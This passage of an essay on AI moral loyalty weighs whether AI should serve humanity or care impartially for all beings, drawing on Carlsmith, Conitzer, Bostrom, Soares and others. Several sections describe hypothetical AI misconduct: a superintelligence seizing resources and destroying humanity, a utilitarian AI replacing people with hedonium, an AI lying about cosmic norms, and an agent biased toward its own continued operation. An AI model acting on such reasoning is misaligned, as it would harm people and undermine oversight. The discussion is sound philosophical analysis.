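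A better argument for loyalty is that people have given the system a job. In Goodin's example, a lifeguard has a special duty to swimmers because somebody appointed her. Similarly, a lawyer works for her client without thinking that he matters more than the other side. An AI could likewise be loyal to humanity without thinking that humans matter more than other beings. Such loyalty would have limits, just as a lawyer may not kill the other side's witnesses to win a case.

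### Adding up human preferences

A system that follows human wishes has to combine the wishes of people who favour different groups. Imagine two nations of 100 people each and some Atlans, who are equally intelligent but not human. Each person gives a weight of 1 to themselves and their compatriots, 0.6 to foreigners and 0.1 to non-humans. The 0.6 is roughly what the average split in the Gallup survey implied, but the 0.1 is invented. The system adds up the weights that all 200 people give to each individual.

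Each human gets 100 × 1 from compatriots and 100 × 0.6 from foreigners, for a total of 160, while each Atlan gets 200 × 0.1, or 20. The system therefore treats one human as equal to eight Atlans. The national preferences cancel out because each human is a compatriot to 100 people and a foreigner to 100. The preference for humans does not cancel out, because the system doesn't ask any Atlans.

National favouritism cancels out only when the nations are the same size. Suppose one nation has 300 people and the other 100, and everyone gives compatriots a weight of 1 and foreigners a weight of 0.6. Each member of the larger nation receives a total weight of 300 + (100 × 0.6) = 360, while each member of the smaller one receives 100 + (300 × 0.6) = 280. The system could restore equality by giving both nations the same total influence, but each person in the smaller nation would have three times as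 much say as each person in the larger one.

The next table adds cases in which the system also asks the Atlans, who give one another a weight of 1 and humans 0.1.

| Who has a say | Each human's total | Each Atlan's total |
|---|---|---|
| Two nations of 100 | 160 | 20 |
| Nations of 300 and 100 | 360 or 280 | 40 |
| Two nations of 100, and 100 Atlans | 170 | 120 |
| Two nations of 100, and 200 Atlans | 180 | 220 |

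When there are as many Atlans as humans, each Atlan gets more than each human, because the humans are divided into two nations and the Atlans are not. The result of adding up everybody's preferences therefore depends on who takes part, how many of them there are and how strongly they favour their own group, so it isn't the same as impartial concern.

Extrapolated volition might do better, because people could favour their own group less after ideal reflection. If everyone came to give foreigners a weight of 1 and non-humans 0.5, each human would get 200 and each Atlan 100. In the experiment that compared deliberation with emotion, though, deliberation made people favour humans over animals more. But a few minutes of deliberation in an online survey is a very poor approximation of knowing everything relevant.

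### Whose wishes go in

Yudkowsky thought that programmers who could make the future follow their own idealised wishes should include everyone else's too. In his series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith lists some of Yudkowsky's reasons, including fairness, not being a jerk, and acting as one would want others to act in the same position.

Carlsmith notes that this generosity extends only to humans. Suppose the programmers already share the world with AI systems when they make their choice, and these systems are at least as intelligent as humans, matter morally and have very different values. He thinks the same reasons would plausibly support including them. Excluding them because they aren't human would be speciesism. The programmers could instead say that including minds with different values would make the future worse by human standards. But many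 humans also have values the programmers dislike, so this reasoning could justify excluding those humans too, and eventually everyone except the programmers.

His argument is persuasive for one AI system that resembles a person, but it is harder to apply to a system that people can copy. In the table, doubling the number of Atlans was enough to put them ahead of the humans. A company could double the number of its AIs in an afternoon and design them to want whatever it wants. A workable rule would have to limit the influence of copies, perhaps by giving all copies of one system a single vote, but this might be unfair to copies that had since lived different lives. Carlsmith accepts that the details are very difficult.

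According to Carlsmith, Yudkowsky advised against creating AIs that matter morally until people are much better prepared for them. This avoids the problem only if developers can tell whether they have created such an AI, and if all of them follow the advice.

Animals raise a different difficulty. A hen has preferences, but a hen who understood economics and could plan for the next century would be so unlike a real hen that the system would have to invent most of her wishes.

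### Guessing what ants would want

The same problem could affect humans if AI became intelligent enough. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Conitzer explores this by putting humans in the AI's position. He imagines that ants have somehow made humans serve them, and writes seven short memoirs by these humans, who serve the ants according to the ants' own concepts rather than what humans think is good for ants.

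In one memoir, the humans build bridges and spear anteaters, but they never study disease, so they cannot help when the colonies start to die. In another, they farm anteaters so they can release them near the colonies and enjoy killing them. Other memoirs describe safer rules, under which the humans may only give the ants information, or may only take actions that the ants would recognise. Under both rules, the humans understand the fungus killing the colonies but cannot use a fungicide against it.

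A later memoir shows what complete loyalty to ants might look like. Humans treat the ant hill as sacred and leave it alone, but they fill other planets with laboratories whose only purpose is to protect ants on Earth. Conitzer observes that this seems troubling from a neutral point of view. It may also disappoint the ants, who might have liked to settle other planets even if that meant living in slightly different hills.

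The last memoir describes something like extrapolated volition. A Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences decides what ants would want if they could understand what humans do. It concludes that some ants would like to travel at nearly the speed of light so they could watch other colonies develop faster. Conitzer doubts that such questions have answers, because an ant able to understand the options would have to be a different creature. If the council instead maximised the ants' pleasure minus their pain, it would be acting on its own theory of what is good for ants.

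This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes extrapolated volition would keep humans in charge. The further a system has to extrapolate, the more its own assumptions determine the answer. It could start by trying to follow human wishes and end up much like an impartial system that had decided for itself what was good for everyone.

Unlike ants, humans can ask questions and learn. If superintelligence were only somewhat cleverer than the best human experts, people could still take part in its decisions, but Conitzer sees little reason to expect so small a gap. A loyal system could also leave people alone in matters they do not understand, although they would miss many of the benefits.

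Conitzer assumes for the sake of argument that people want AI to serve them, and takes no side on whether they should. But he suggests that the choice depends partly on whether there are moral facts. If there are, a superintelligence might discover and act on them, which would make it less frightening to leave decisions to it. People might still dislike what it discovered, and he asks whether we would accept it if the right thing turned out to be letting humanity gradually die out and filling the universe with lizards. Williams asked a similar question about benevolent extraterrestrials, and people who would side with humanity in that case have a reason to want a loyal AI.

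### Whether impartial concern would arise by itself

Some people hope that a sufficiently intelligent machine would care about everybody without instructions. Yudkowsky and Soares reject this. They say that they care about minds of every kind, including minds that run on computer chips and have nothing like human values, and that this is one of their reasons for opposing the rush to build superintelligence. Their argument has four steps:

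1. Most possible minds do not care about the variety or welfare of other minds.
2. A superintelligence built without much better understanding would therefore probably not care about them either.
3. It would want resources, and would take them from humans and from any other civilisation within reach.
4. It might feel nothing itself, and would have no particular reason to create other beings that did.

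The future would then be terrible from an impartial point of view as well as a human one. Soares illustrates this with a 2023 parable in which an AI destroys humanity and then the young civilisations of other stars, and uses what it takes to stage endless puppet shows. The shows are so complex that no two speeches are alike, but nobody is left to watch them, and the AI feels no satisfaction. Replacing humans with something cleverer would not have led to new kinds of happiness.

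If the argument is right, Page's reported position fails by its own standard, because the survival of AI would not guarantee the survival of anything worth having. People who put humans first and people who weigh all minds equally would also both advise waiting for now. Yudkowsky and Soares want humanity to build superintelligence eventually and to share the future with very different minds. They would consider it dystopian to fix the values of 21st-century humans for ever.

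Many critics dispute the second step. Language models learn from human writing, which contains much concern for others, so they may not resemble a mind picked at random from all possible ones. A powerful AI would also need very little kindness to spare humanity. If it cared about existing people even a millionth as much as about its other goals, it might leave them the Earth, which is a tiny part of what it could use.

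The reply to these critics is that an AI's slight concern for humans may be aimed at the wrong thing. The AI might care about an idealised version of humans and replace the real ones, much as a breeder who loves dogs may create a breed that can barely breathe. Neither side can prove its case with evidence from today's models. They give less speciesist answers than people do on tests of speciesism, but this may only reflect what training has rewarded.

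Even if Soares is right that developers must build concern in deliberately, his argument does not establish how widely that concern should extend. A developer could accept the whole argument and still choose to build an AI that cares only about humans.

### What an impartial maximiser might do with humans

An AI could also endanger humanity by caring about everybody in the wrong way. Carlsmith points out that a system following classical utilitarianism, which aims at the greatest total of pleasure minus pain, would in theory kill everyone if it had enough power. Human bodies are an inefficient way of producing pleasure, so the system would use their atoms to make what philosophers call hedonium, matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible.

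Loyalty to humanity in general doesn't protect any particular human from a system that maximises. Suppose the resources that support one person, who feels 1 unit of pleasure a day, could instead run a machine that felt 1,000. An impartial maximiser would replace the person. So would a maximiser that counted human pleasure eight times as much as a machine's, since the person's pleasure would then count as only 8 units against the machine's 1,000. Even a system that cared only about humans might replace those now alive with a larger number who needed less space and were easier to please.

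The danger comes from maximising a total, not from impartial concern itself. Cochrane's theory gives every sentient being equal basic rights, presumably including the right not to be turned into something happier. A utilitarian could also answer that letting an AI kill for the greater good would, in practice, almost certainly lead to something much worse. This answer is sensible for now, but it would fail if the AI really did know best.

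Carlsmith proposes instead that people, and the AIs they build, be what he calls nice. A nice agent gives some weight to what others want simply because they want it. It does not have to do everything they want, since some of them are sadists. It also respects boundaries, such as a person's body, home and property, even when it could put what they protect to better use.

Carlsmith explains the difference these boundaries make by imagining a group of humans who love paperclips. They are kind, obey the law, and spend their own money filling their garages with paperclips. A liberal society would leave them alone, as it does stamp collectors. He then supposes that they work so hard that they honestly acquire most of the world's wealth, and eventually turn most of the galaxies within reach into paperclips, while everybody else lives safely and comfortably. Carlsmith thinks this would be a catastrophic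 waste, but he does not think it would resemble murder or justify the violence that people may use against murderers.

The same distinction applies to AI with unfamiliar values. People may defend themselves against a system that tries to kill them or seize their property. A peaceful system that merely wants different things is more like a competitor, and Carlsmith thinks a tolerant society should probably give it some influence. He would even consider extending this tolerance to sophisticated AIs that feel nothing, partly because he doubts that so much should depend morally on our present idea of consciousness.

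Carlsmith admits that boundaries don't settle everything. He asks whether wild animals own their territory, and whether a government may tax rich paperclip lovers to help the poor. Boundaries also don't excuse cruelty in private. Parents may not torture their children at home, and Carlsmith says the same should apply to anyone who could create suffering minds on a personal computer. An AI that respects boundaries would therefore still need a view about whose suffering counts, which is where the human-serving and impartial designs differ.

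### Norms that other civilisations might share

Humans and animals may not be the only beings with a stake in how an AI behaves. Bostrom's draft paper *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (2024) argues that powerful beings, which he calls the cosmic host, probably exist elsewhere. They could be advanced civilisations in a very large universe, the creators of a simulation we live in, gods, or superintelligences that humans will build later.

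These beings might share norms, as nations share the Geneva Conventions. Members of the host that cannot meet might still coordinate by predicting one another's choices and adjusting their own. Bostrom thinks people would have reason to respect such norms and to build AI that becomes "a good cosmic citizen". Disregarding the norms could be dangerous. It could also be wrong, as it would be for a strong passenger to close the window of a sleeping compartment when everyone else has asked to keep it open.

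This argument counts against unlimited loyalty to humanity, but it does not clearly support impartial concern. Bostrom allows that the norms might let each civilisation use some resources for its own purposes, much as most people think parents may favour their own children. He also leaves open whether the norms give every being an equal say, and lists several possibilities, including one vote per person, one per civilisation, one per unit of energy, and more votes for the powerful. He says humans should not simply pick the scheme they find fairest and insist on it.

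One objection is that nobody knows what the norms are or whether any exist. Bostrom answers that a superintelligence would be better placed than humans to work this out. This is true, but people could not check its conclusions. If an AI announced that the cosmic host wanted humanity to give up the Earth, people could not tell whether it was right, mistaken or lying.

Norms among the powerful could also be unjust to the weak. In the example of the two nations, the humans agreed among themselves on how much everybody mattered, and the Atlans did badly because nobody had asked them. If the members of the cosmic host agreed on norms without asking humans, humans would be in the Atlans' position. Bostrom suggests that morality itself may partly consist of such norms, perhaps in an idealised form. People who think slavery would be wrong even if every society accepted it will be unwilling to defer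 to the host's norms to that extent.

Loyalty to humanity and concern for other beings may conflict less than they seem to, because human wishes are fairly easy to satisfy. Bostrom says that people would much rather have one galaxy for certain than a 1% chance of a hundred. If so, an AI could secure a very good future for humanity with a small share of what it controlled and leave the rest for others. This compromise would fail if resources were scarce, for example if two species needed the same medicine and there wasn't enough for both.

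Bostrom and Soares both consider interests beyond humanity's, but they disagree about delay. Bostrom thinks the host would probably oppose pauses that made humans much more likely never to build superintelligence. It might well want them to solve the problem of controlling AI first, provided this did not put the whole project at risk. Yudkowsky and Soares want people to stop for the foreseeable future. Agreeing to be impartial would not settle the disagreement, because it depends largely on whether a long pause could end and on what a hastily built system would do.

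### A model that represents many identities

A different hope is that language models are already less partial than people because of how they learn. *Justice After Identity* (Neuman, 2026) starts from John Rawls's veil of ignorance. Rawls asked people to choose principles for society as though they did not know their own class, race, sex or talents, so that nobody could favour themselves. People find this hard, because a rich man who imagines being poor still has a rich man's experience.

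A language model has no nationality, family or wealth, but it has learned from the writing of people of every background. Neuman suggests that a model might approach impartiality by taking on many identities, rather than by setting them aside as Rawls proposed. He contrasts this "view from everywhere" with the philosopher Thomas Nagel's "view from nowhere".

Neuman presents this as a hypothesis and gives reasons to doubt it. Rich, educated and English-speaking people produce far more text than others. A model that sounds fair might be reasoning impartially, but it might also be averaging the opinions it has read, repeating those of dominant institutions, or using language its developer rewarded. Researchers have measured different rankings of nationalities in models' choices, which also suggests that learning from many kinds of people is not enough to make a model impartial.

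He proposes several tests to separate these explanations. Researchers could give a model a role, such as a rich man or a poor woman, and check whether its judgement changes. They could also describe invented groups, such as the Orins, Belans and Taves, with different incomes and levels of health. If researchers then swapped in the names of real groups, kept the facts the same, and the model's decision changed, the model would be responding to the names.

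Even a model that passed would have learned only from human identities. Some people have written movingly on behalf of hens, but humans chose what to write, so the model's view is not quite from everywhere. As with the pooled preferences of the two nations, favouritism between human groups may partly cancel out while favouritism towards humans remains.

Rawls's veil of ignorance could cover more beings than he intended. Neuman notes that someone who has an equal chance of being anybody and wants the best expected result will choose as a utilitarian would. If she might also turn out to be any sentient animal, she would care a great deal about farmed chickens. An AI model could reason from this position as easily as from a human one, but its developers would have to want it to.

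Neuman also warns that a model could lose whatever impartiality it has. A chatbot that only gives advice gains nothing from its recommendations, but an AI agent with lasting goals and control over money might benefit from staying in operation, which would make its advice about whether to replace it suspect. A fair chooser might need not to know whether she was human or artificial. Neuman recommends using models as advisers and argues that human welfare should remain primary until there is stronger evidence that AI systems matter morally.

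### What developers and governments ask for

Developers already have to make some of these choices. Anthropic published the current form of *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) on 21 January 2026. The document describes the values Anthropic wants its Claude models to have and says it plays a crucial role in training them. Carlsmith, who argued for tolerance towards AIs with different values, is one of its two lead authors. Several Claude models are listed as contributors, so AI systems had at least some part in writing the rules for their successors.

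Semafor's *Anthropic vows to protect humanity with AI ‘constitution’* (2026) reports that the constitution requires Claude not to "kill or disempower" humanity. This rule protects all nations together and doesn't require Claude to count a human's pain for more than an animal's, so both an impartial system and one loyal to humanity could follow it. It is closest to Carlsmith's idea of boundaries because it forbids certain actions whatever good they might do. For example, it would stop a utilitarian AI from replacing people with hedonium.

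*Anthropic rewrites Claude’s guiding principles* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic entertains the idea that Claude might have "some kind of consciousness or moral status". If Claude did, the rule protecting humanity would need a justification that took Claude's interests into account too. One could argue that people cannot yet check what an AI values, so a firm limit on its power is reasonable even if it deserves moral concern. Societies restrict what strangers may do for similar reasons, without thinking that strangers matter less.

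OpenAI's equivalent document is the Model Spec, which the company describes in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (25 March 2026) as a formal framework for how its models should behave. The post says that AI should benefit more people and that its control should not be "concentrated in the hands of a few". This language describes AI designed to serve people of all nations. It addresses who should benefit from AI and help to shape it, but leaves open how a model should weigh a hen's suffering or its own possible interests.

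Governments have been more willing to mention the nation. China's Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, require services to uphold "core socialist values". The US AI Action Plan of July 2025 calls for leading open models (ones anyone can download) "founded on American values".

Reflecting a nation's values is different from giving its citizens more weight. The Chinese measures also require providers to prevent discrimination, including by nationality, so a model could follow them and still treat a Finnish and a Chinese patient alike. Similarly, the American belief that all people are created equal counts against favouring Americans. A model that reflects a nation's values would favour its citizens only if one of those values was that compatriots come first, or if a government told the model to serve its own citizens at other people's expense.
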